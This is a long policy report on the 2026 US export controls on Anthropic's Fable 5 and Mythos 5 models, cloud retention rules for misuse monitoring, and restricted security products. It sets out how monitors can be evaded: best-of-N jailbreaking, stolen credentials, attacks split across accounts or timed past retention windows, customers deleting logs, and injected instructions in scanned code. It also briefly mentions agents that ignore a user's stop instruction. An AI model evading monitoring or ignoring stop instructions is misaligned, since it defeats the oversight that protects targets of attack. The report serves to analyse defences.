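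Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that even "deemed" exports, meaning access by foreigners inside the country, no longer needed a licence. According to the German broadcaster DW, his letter said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant bypasses.

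Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic restored its own services first and said the three cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recorded the model working on Bedrock the same day.

### What a nationality check would have required

On June 12, Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". On June 30, it explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could not block only the foreign users in time. This explanation is plausible, given the deadline and the penalties. The complete shutdown also fits Sacks's claim that officials had wanted the model fixed or withdrawn.

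The order used the export regulations' definition of a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations not incorporated there. A user's location is therefore not enough to establish whether they are a foreign person. A French student in Boston on a temporary visa might count as foreign, while a French citizen with permanent residence would not. An American in Paris was not a foreign national, but the letter also restricted sending the models out of the United States, so it is unclear whether she could have used them.

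For direct accounts, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or residence from every user. Its identity check for security professionals, which uses a photo ID and a selfie, would not always have been enough, because a driving licence can prove someone's identity without showing their citizenship. A foreign passport would not have been enough to exclude someone either, since its holder may live in the United States lawfully. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people". Even if all of them had sent documents, a check at sign-up would not have shown who was using an account on a given day.

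To screen users on a cloud platform, Anthropic would first have had to ask the platform who its customers were. AWS knows who holds and pays for each account, and could have excluded companies incorporated abroad. Even the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would not have required AWS to check a customer's staff. An American company can have an office in Toronto, and the platform cannot tell from the company's account where each employee was born. Anthropic received Fable prompts from Bedrock under its 30-day storage rule, but users rarely mention their citizenship in prompts.

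The employer would have had to check its own staff. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that compliance could extend beyond direct logins to internal tools, automated agents and any other system that sends prompts to the model, if foreign employees, contractors or affiliates use them even indirectly.

Suppose an American bank has built a tool that answers staff questions by sending them all to Fable under one API key. The personnel department probably knows which employees are foreign nationals, but the tool doesn't have that information. The bank would have to link each question to a person, look up that person's status and send foreign employees' questions to another model. If an agent ran overnight and emailed a report to forty people, the bank would also have to check the status of all forty.

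If the tool came from another company, the chain would be longer. In the database example, ClickHouse would have had to ask the retailer whether its analyst was eligible, or rely on the retailer's promise that she was. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 to have the order set aside.

Lutnick's June 26 letter exempted the foreign employees of the approved partners and of Anthropic from the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An engineer from Canada or China could then use Mythos 5 if her employer was on the government's list, just as under Anthropic's own allow-list. None of the commitments Anthropic published on June 30 involved checking nationality, and apparently nobody ever carried out the check that the order had called for.

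Nationality would probably not have been a good test of who was dangerous. A foreign intelligence service can use an American's stolen credentials or set up an American company, and the operators of the fraudulent Claude accounts had already shown how easily people could hide behind other identities. The order also excluded British and Canadian researchers who worked at Anthropic.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

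Lutnick's letter of June 12 was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to formally approve such letters and did not review this one.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using these grounds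 against every foreign person.

A larger problem is whether someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, export law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, even if nothing crosses a border. An engineer who handles a model's weights may well receive technology in this sense, but a customer gets only the text that the model produces.

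Until then, BIS had taken a narrow view of when remote use counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat using software over the cloud as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In a 2016 rule, it also explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

According to Harvard Law Review, the government's best argument is that a model's abilities can be copied through distillation, as Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing with Claude. The essay replies that programmers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a particular answer from a model might itself be controlled technology, for example if it contained information necessary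 to develop a controlled item. That avoids the question of whether the model was released, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

These arguments make the order look legally weak. In a June 18 letter to the Commerce Department, House members wrote that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which may have left the court with little to decide.

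Congress has considered giving the department clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would require foreign entities to have a licence to access controlled items through a cloud service, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it then went to the Senate's banking committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*.

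The Senate had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not name the Act among them. Even if the Act became law, the government would presumably still have to show that a hosted model was an item the Act covered.

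BIS issued a rule on remote access on November 16, without waiting for Congress. It concerns foreign companies' access to advanced American chips and servers through data centres abroad. Like Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, the rule deals more with renting computing power than with sending prompts to someone else's model.

### The White House and the lists of early customers

On July 17, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the White House was taking over decisions about which companies could use the most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. That week, the government had launched a program called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI would reportedly need the government's approval for the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak.

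Other outlets repeated the report with varying confidence. The Next Web reported that a change had already happened, and Quartz (2026) described a new central body that would have authority over partners. The Greek site Reporter.gr wrote only that the program could give the White House a decisive role.

A White House official denied the report, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. According to Reporter.gr, the official also said that companies still decide the timing and extent of their releases. The denial does not fully rule out the report, because a government can leave release decisions to a company and still object to particular customers.

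The government had approved customers at least once by then. In June, Anthropic referred to restoring Mythos 5 to the "approved set" of providers. After Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

OpenAI's case is less clear. On June 26, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners, while OpenAI said that their participation "has been shared with the government", which is a weaker arrangement than approval.

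All this was formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2 told federal agencies to set up a framework for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to identify "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this path. A company that had seen Anthropic lose its two best models within hours might not have felt free to refuse.

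On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) noted that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were. CNBC's account of a general power to approve customers therefore remains unconfirmed. In October, Anthropic introduced joint review with the US government for its highest access tier, which gave officials a part in choosing some customers.

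### The case for government approval, and the objections

Governments restrict access to AI models to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, the reason Fortune (2026) gave for the limits on GPT-5.6. There are good reasons not to leave the screening of customers entirely to developers. An intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking company works for a foreign government, which a developer is unlikely to discover from incorporation papers. Developers also earn money from every customer they approve. While objecting to the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

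Sacks defended the order on June 13, though he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on general sale. By the end of the month he was warning against restricting access in general. He wrote that Trump's strategy had been to win the AI race through innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that rivalled American models on at least one independent test, he added that other countries would not follow American rules.

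The strength of the case for the restriction depends on how good Chinese models are. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If they are, a hostile state loses little when the US government denies it access to Mythos, while companies waiting for approval go without a tool for defending themselves. Anthropic maintained on June 30 that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, the restriction would still deny hostile states a capability they couldn't get elsewhere.

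Allied countries had a different complaint, which was that the order treated them like adversaries. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that it "was not well thought-out" because it banned even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Reuters found that this also puzzled some experts who favour export controls on advanced models. At the G7 summit in June, there was much talk of "tech sovereignty", meaning not having to rely on American companies, though Axios added that foreign leaders knew they could not do without the leading models. A specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) thought American firms could adapt to a narrow directive, but a sweeping one might push innovation offshore.

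Others objected to how the government made the decision. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the question of who may use these models is moving from open politics into national security. A company that Anthropic turned down in April could at least tell that Anthropic had made the decision. Under an unpublished framework, a company left off the list may not be able to tell whether the developer or the government objected to it, or whether anyone considered it at all.

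## Monitoring for misuse when prompts pass through another company's cloud, June to December 2026

A developer that cannot screen every user can still monitor how they use its model. Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to cloud customers it had never screened, and used classifiers to block dangerous requests as they arrived. Anthropic also wanted every request and answer stored for 30 days so it could search for misuse the classifiers had missed. On Bedrock, this required access to prompts that AWS had always kept from model developers.

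### Misuse that a single request does not reveal

A classifier that reads one conversation has no record of what the same person asked yesterday or from another account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Security staff ask such questions every day, but when one person asks them all about one company, they could also be preparation for an attack.

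Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If a filter stops each version 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 versions gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But anyone who saw the 300 requests together would recognise the attack.

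Stolen credentials are also hard to spot from a single request, because each of a thief's requests can look ordinary. Anthropic reported that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers.

Both companies also wanted to catch AI agents that misbehave without anyone intending it, for example by continuing a task after the user has told them to stop.

Any such monitoring requires some record of earlier requests, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, pointed out in CBINews' *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). The companies and their customers disagreed about how much of this record to keep, where to store it and who could read it.

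### Why customers had chosen Bedrock

According to InfoQ, Bedrock got through customers' procurement, legal reviews and security questionnaires because prompts were guaranteed to stay within AWS. Many customers also had zero data retention (ZDR). A hospital that already had a contract with AWS for handling patient data could start using Claude without negotiating another with Anthropic.

Anthropic had accepted the guarantee for its earlier models, and the new rule did not change how AWS handled them.

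### The 30-day rule of June 9

The rule took effect when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. It covers all Mythos-class models and any later model that Anthropic designates a "Covered Model" because of similar capabilities. By default, prompts and answers are kept for 30 days on every route and then deleted automatically, unless the safety systems have flagged them or the law requires longer storage. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer apps and many business accounts, so the rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, either directly with Anthropic or on a cloud platform.

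AWS implemented the rule through a setting called the data retention mode. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* describes three main modes. With "none", nobody stores the prompts. With "default", AWS may store them if the model's own rules require it, but the developer does not receive them. With "provider_data_share", AWS may also pass them to the developer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required the third mode, and Bedrock rejected requests to them from customers who had chosen either of the others.

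Customers could set the mode for a whole account or for one project within it, and the project's setting took priority. A bank could choose "none" for its account and allow sharing only in a project set up for Fable. Choosing the sharing mode did not send prompts for other models to their developers, because each model had its own requirements.

AWS wrote in its launch post that data from customers who opted in would "leave AWS's data and security boundary", but in a shorter launch notice it still promoted Bedrock as keeping customers' data within AWS (AWS, 2026). When Fable's filter blocked a request and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, AWS did not share the Opus answer. Anthropic presumably saw the request that triggered the filter, but not the reply the customer received.

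By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the stored conversations. Automated systems searched them, and a small group of approved reviewers could open anything the systems flagged. A tamper-proof log recorded each time a reviewer did so. Eligible customers could also encrypt the data with keys they managed themselves and receive logs of who had accessed it.

### Objections from regulated firms

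Customers who trusted Anthropic's reviewers could still have trouble with the contracts. Under the June rule, Anthropic became a sub-processor, a company that handles data on behalf of a supplier the customer has already approved. According to InfoQ, a regulated firm would have to amend its data-processing agreements, update its list of sub-processors and review the legal basis for each use of the model.

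American healthcare organisations need a business associate agreement with companies that handle patient data for them. One Bedrock user, quoted by InfoQ, had such an agreement with AWS and asked how to get one with Anthropic. A German user called the rule a "deal breaker". *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft, which sells Claude on Foundry, had restricted its own employees' use of the new models.

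Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between customers and model developers. Without that, he wrote, it was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". He also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. AWS is an American company, so European customers already faced this risk with anything it stored. But before the June rule, customers with zero data retention (ZDR) left no stored prompts to demand.

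Farris also criticised how AWS had introduced the setting. AWS released it at the same time as the models, without notifying customers' security teams in advance. Only a subsection of the documentation explained how a company could forbid data sharing across all its accounts. AWS's activity logs recorded changes to the setting under a different name from ordinary Bedrock events, so existing alarms could miss them. An engineer with the right permissions might therefore have turned on sharing before the security team knew it was possible. AWS later advised customers to use Fable in a separate project.

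Anthropic replied that it did not want the data for training and had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors had no similar rule. It still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It was giving up sales to keep the rule, which suggests it took this reason seriously.

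The argument supports storing prompts for some time, but not specifically for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued only for "a meaningful period of time". An attacker who knows the storage limit can also spread an attack over several months, though that slows it down.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

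On August 19, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system intended to let it keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI already ran automated checks on each interaction, and the new system would also look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI was testing it with early customers. The system was for eligible enterprise and API customers, and people on ordinary ChatGPT plans kept their existing settings.

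OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two places to store the records. In the zero data retention (ZDR) version, they stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. The name is a little misleading, since OpenAI does not retain the prompts but they still exist for as long as the customer stores them. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the records itself, encrypted with keys held by the customer.

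Automated systems search the records in both versions. If they find a possible danger, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff cannot read the flagged content, but the customer can investigate it and may share parts of it with OpenAI to appeal a decision. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because it must report such material by law.

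A program cannot ordinarily search encrypted text, so the system needs a way to decrypt it without letting OpenAI's staff see it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, discusses several techniques for this, including confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, the processor runs a program in protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. In remote attestation, the hardware proves to an outsider which program it is running. A customer could use both to release its key only to a program it had approved. Tetali listed software updates among the remaining problems, presumably because each update changes the program that the customer approved.

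OpenAI did not say in its August announcement which of these techniques it used. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* found few details of how the system would work or handle false alarms. Gogia thought that the design was entirely feasible, since security products have long worked from indirect signals, but that customers would have trouble verifying it.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September, and by November 23 it was citing one in its API documentation. By then it also required anyone using zero data retention (ZDR) with the new system to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. After written notice, OpenAI could withdraw ordinary ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model. It would then keep encrypted records on its own systems, with no human review unless the law required it. The November terms do not specify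 who holds the keys to those records.

OpenAI described all this for its own API. The published terms for its models on Bedrock, where AWS stores the flagged traffic, do not mention Private Safety Processing.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system on September 1, after developing it with more than 100 customers and the three cloud companies. The customers included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the records. Help Net Security points out that these were large buyers that chose to take part, so their views may not be typical of the market.

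Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three options that customers can turn on separately. Customers can store the records in their own cloud account, for example in Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage or Google Cloud Storage. They can also encrypt the records with their own keys, or choose fully automated review, which removes Anthropic's human reviewers. Anthropic does not charge for these options, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data.

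Anthropic runs the detection, Wells Fargo's security chief said in a statement for the launch. Its automated systems search a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, or activity suggesting a stolen credential. They send flags straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic has not said how long the window is, so it is hard to judge how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection.

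The customer's staff are better placed than Anthropic's to judge some alerts. If a bank's testers ask Claude to help them break into a payment system, the bank can check whether anyone authorised the test. Many regulated firms also restrict who may see legal advice or unpublished financial information, and their own reviewers are already cleared to see it. But the customer now has to provide staff to handle the alerts. A large bank will already have a security team for this, but a smaller firm may not.

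In August, before Anthropic's announcement, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with automated review, the customer holds both, so in that respect Anthropic gave its customers more control than OpenAI did.

Separate storage could make it harder to connect related activity. Anthropic had justified the 30-day rule partly by citing misuse spread over several accounts. If a group steals API keys from five companies and splits an attack evenly across the keys, each company's storage will contain about a fifth of the evidence. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether its systems compare one customer's traffic with another's.

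Anthropic said it was working to support other companies' products built on Claude if their customers were eligible, but it has not explained who would get the flag when a prompt sent through such a product is flagged. In the ClickHouse example, a flag on the retail analyst's question could go to ClickHouse or to the retailer, but only the retailer could easily ask her why she had sent it.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

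Both systems work best when the customer is honest and the person misusing the model is a thief or an employee. The customer gets the alert, reads the conversation and can shut off the person's access. It has a strong reason to do so, and it knows more about the person than the developer does.

If a customer is planning an attack, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may send the warning to the attackers. Anthropic did not say whether it would receive a copy of the alerts or a count of them. Its filter still blocks requests as they arrive, whatever happens to the stored records. Anthropic says that its enforcement systems continue to apply to customers with zero data retention (ZDR) who are waiting for the new system, and that it may withdraw their ZDR exemption in response to misuse. To do so, it would first have to find out about the misuse, perhaps from repeated blocked requests.

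OpenAI is in a somewhat better position, because it gets the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the account without the customer's help. But a severe cyber alert could come from a criminal or a legitimate testing company, and OpenAI cannot read the conversation to tell which. The customer decides what evidence to share, so a dishonest one could share only evidence that makes it look legitimate. It could also close the account and start again elsewhere.

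For these cases, OpenAI has a stronger measure called Safety Retention. If it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a specific customer, keep the content its classifiers flag, and have people read it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, so a dishonest customer would know that OpenAI was watching and would probably stop using the model for attacks before OpenAI had collected any evidence.

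A customer that controls the storage might also delete records or cut off the developer's access to them. The company serving the model could probably detect missing records by comparing the number stored with the number of requests it had answered. Neither company explained in its announcement how it would deal with this. Both offer their systems only to organisations they have found eligible, so they still depend on their checks of the account holder.

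### How Bedrock's rules changed

The sharing rule on Bedrock was three days old when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable on June 12. Fable came back on July 1. By July 26, Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers, in an earlier version of its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, that retained data "stays in AWS". On August 24, an answer on AWS's customer forum, AWS re:Post, still showed "provider_data_share" as Fable's only mode, though the answer may have been weeks old. It is therefore unclear when AWS stopped sharing prompts with Anthropic, or how many it had shared.

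The change was definite by September 1, when Fable 5.1 came out with a new mode called "aws_review". According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of AWS's announcement, AWS would keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and Amazon staff could review them. AWS no longer shared the data with Anthropic, but it still had to store the data unless the customer had an exemption, so Willing's headline that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement was too strong.

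In early November, AWS said that it stored all Fable traffic for automated checks and that its staff might review anything the classifiers flagged. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would have zero data retention until December 31. By November 23, AWS had extended the "aws_review" requirement to Fable 5.2. The November version of AWS's *Data retention* calls the old sharing mode "legacy" and says that AWS no longer shares any data when customers choose it. Customers who had already turned it on could leave it on, and AWS would treat their data as if they had chosen the new mode.

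Customers also had to ask a different company for an exemption. The October version of AWS's *Data retention* says that Anthropic managed ZDR eligibility for Claude and sends customers to their Anthropic representative. A month later, AWS told customers to contact its own staff, who would find out whether they were eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Anthropic originally intended to look for patterns of misuse itself, but on Bedrock it now depends on AWS to do this. If an attacker divides the work between a Bedrock account and a direct Anthropic account, neither company has all the prompts. The companies could still share technical clues, as Anthropic said it did with other companies after the distillation campaigns, but AWS has not published a procedure for telling Anthropic what its reviewers find.

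### The limit on approved access through Bedrock

The change also affected security professionals who wanted Anthropic's models with fewer safeguards. On December 2, Anthropic said that its Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated safety flags by default and that Bedrock "doesn't yet support" this, although AWS had been saying since September that its staff could review flagged Fable traffic.

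Anthropic does not specify whose review it needs. If it means review by its own staff, the two statements can both be true. AWS says that review by the model's developer is "not supported today", which fits this reading. Alternatively, AWS may have permission to review the traffic but has not set up a process that meets the program's requirements.

As a result, the program was open on Bedrock only to organisations exempt from data retention, for which Anthropic does not require the review. The Bedrock customers who could get the most dangerous answers were therefore also those whose prompts nobody stored, so nobody could later search their records for signs of a slow attack or a stolen key. Anthropic had checked these organisations and could still filter their requests, but it relied more on that check than it did for an ordinary Fable customer.

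### The other platforms, and the wait for the new system

On Google's Agent Platform, too, retained Fable data stayed in the platform's own cloud, according to Anthropic's October instructions. Approved security customers there also had to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. This may be why Anthropic could offer them all its access tiers on Google Cloud but not on Bedrock.

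Microsoft Foundry sets retention for a whole Azure subscription, the unit in which customers manage and pay for Microsoft's cloud services, so a customer with zero data retention had to create a separate subscription for Fable. Anthropic promised that retained data would stay in AWS or Google Cloud, but made no such promise for Foundry. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic holds the data itself, as it does for direct accounts.

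Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not generally available on any of these routes by December 2. Anthropic had planned to introduce it in phases and make it broadly available in the autumn, and its help page still described what customers could do "once" it was available. Some customers may already have been using it, but Anthropic had not announced a first phase or named any customers using it.

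Until it opened, eligible organisations could use Fable with ZDR for internal work. Companies that built products on Claude needed separate terms with Anthropic to offer Fable with ZDR to their customers. The exemption solved the firms' contractual problem, but it meant that nobody searched for patterns across these accounts' requests, which Anthropic had called essential in August. The exemption was due to end on Bedrock on December 31, after which AWS planned to store all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

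## Restricted models inside security products and services, August to December 2026

Access tiers, filters and stored prompts are all controls on people who send requests to a model. On August 21, 2026, Anthropic announced that customers would be able to use some of Claude Mythos 5's capabilities through a product that ran the model on a set task and returned only the result. They would not be able to send requests to the model themselves.

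### Results without access to the model

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when users have direct access to the model, because a malicious user can then try to steer it towards something harmful. The risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. For example, users of a software repair tool would get a list of patches written by Mythos but could not ask it for an exploit.

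The ability to steer the model matters because an attack usually takes several requests. Someone with direct access can ask the model to find a flaw, then to write code that exploits it, and can reword any request it refuses. In a product with a set task, the maker writes the instructions and chooses which parts of the answer the customer sees.

Anthropic had already let people without access to Mythos receive its findings. In May, it changed its rules so that Project Glasswing partners could tell others who might face the same threats, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists regulators, open-source maintainers and the press among the possible recipients. Partners chose who received each finding, but a security product delivers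 findings to anyone who buys it.

Anthropic applied the argument to its own code scanner, Claude Security, and invited other firms to build on Mythos 5. Many already had products that used weaker Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* names CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz among the companies putting Opus 4.7 into their security platforms. The August announcement named no partner products that ran on Mythos, but interested firms could register through a form.

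### What a Claude Security customer can do

Claude Security entered public beta on April 30 with Opus 4.7, moved to Mythos 5 in August, and was running on Mythos 5.2 by mid-November. A company using it needs a Claude Enterprise plan and a premium seat for each user but, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, does not need approval under the Cyber Verification Program.

According to the late-October version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the customer first connects up to eight repositories, where programmers store code and its history. Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes how the software is deployed, who can reach it and which risks the customer accepts. It then scans for flaws, checks its findings to remove false alarms, and scans again as the code changes.

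The customer's staff receive a report on each flaw with its location, severity and advice on fixing it. Clicking "Fix" opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a model the customer is already allowed to use. Any chat about the project also uses one of those models. A person must approve every patch.

Suppose the retailer from the ClickHouse example buys an Enterprise plan and has its online shop scanned. Its programmers might learn that a search box lets outsiders read customer records. If they then asked the chat for a working attack, the request would go to a model with whatever safeguards normally apply to the retailer.

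This still gives the retailer more than Claude Fable would, since Claude Security runs the searches for hard-to-find flaws that Fable should block. Help Net Security reported Anthropic's statement that, according to an unnamed security firm, one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. For these findings, Anthropic relies on the product's limits instead of checking the customer.

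Mythos scans run only in the app that Anthropic hosts. A separate plugin scans code inside the customer's Claude Code session, but it uses only models the customer already has. A company that uses Claude only through Bedrock would need an Enterprise plan to get a Mythos scan, though it could buy the plan through AWS's marketplace. Anthropic would then have a direct contract with the company. Claude Security also does not offer zero data retention, so Anthropic may keep data to deal with violations of its usage policy.

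### Three ways to serve outside customers

Firms in the Cyber Verification Program need separate approval for each service or product that uses Mythos for outside customers. As of December 2, Anthropic limited ordinary approval to internal use, meaning security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug hunting also counts as internal if the researcher is not doing it for a client.

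In a managed service, the approved firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. For example, a security consultancy could use the model to test a hospital's network with permission and deliver a report, but the hospital could not send prompts or see the model's raw output. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it left open whether security vendors could use the model on their clients' systems, but it was now accepting applications for such services.

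A constrained product lets customers use the software directly but gives them no way to direct the model or read its raw output. A tool that monitors a company's network and alerts the company could qualify. Anthropic was accepting applications for constrained products too, but only for defensive work at the lowest of the program's three access tiers, and only with data retention.

The retention rule apparently kept such products off Bedrock, where only organisations exempt from retention could join the program. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards might eventually remove this obstacle. Help Net Security reported in November that the system was in private beta with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe, among others.

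Anthropic classes every other customer-facing product as unconstrained, including any that passes customers' prompts to the model. A chat tool like ClickHouse Assistant would be unconstrained if it ran on a model with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic was not yet taking applications for unconstrained products.

Anthropic's rules do not specify how much influence over the model counts as directing it, so the boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. A product that scans code has to read text its customer wrote, and someone could hide instructions to the model in that text. Claude Security also lets customers edit the threat model and add documents, and both affect what the scan reports.

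### What the applicant discloses and signs

An owner or administrator of an approved account registers the service or product in Anthropic's online portal. For a managed service, the firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. For a constrained product, the firm explains what the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it. The firm also provides links to the product and can add supporting material.

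In both applications, the applicant must name a security contact and give the name and title of the company officer who signs off. The applicant also accepts a contract called the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, and can't edit or withdraw the application after submitting it. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

The text of the addendum does not appear to be public, and a late-October copy of the list of terms on Anthropic's website had no entry describing it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it requires the firm to check its own customers' identities, accept audits or pay for harm those customers cause. OpenAI published its own addendum, so prospective customers can see the corresponding duties before they apply.

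Serving customers without explicit approval violates the program's terms and is grounds for removal. A firm on a Team plan could do this by accident because the reduced safeguards apply to everyone in its organisation. Anthropic therefore tells these firms not to serve any customers from that organisation until it has approved the service. Firms that use Anthropic's API can keep customer traffic in a separate workspace where safeguards are not reduced.

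### The Data Ingenious announcement

Data Ingenious Global, a company in Jaipur, India, makes the email platform XgenPlus. It said in a statement on November 21 that it had gained access to Mythos 5.2. The next day its chief executive, Ajay Data, wrote on X that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers", as The Tech Portal reported.

The statement, more cautious than the post, described plans to use the model on XgenPlus and on ZenithAI, an AI platform that customers run on their own premises. The model would analyse source code, find flaws and help fix them, subject to technical validation and the conditions of access. The company did not disclose its access tier, who could use the model or what it had run so far.

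The simplest explanation is that Data Ingenious planned to scan its own products with Mythos. Its customers would get more secure email software without using the model themselves, and the company would need approval only for internal use. "Delivered to our customers" would be a loose but defensible description of this plan.

The post could also mean that the company was selling security work or a product that ran on Mythos, in which case it would have needed separate approval. The published accounts don't show that it had this approval or that it served anyone without it. The company may even have been using Claude Security, which gives Enterprise customers Mythos scans without requiring them to join the verification program, though "access" would then overstate what it had.

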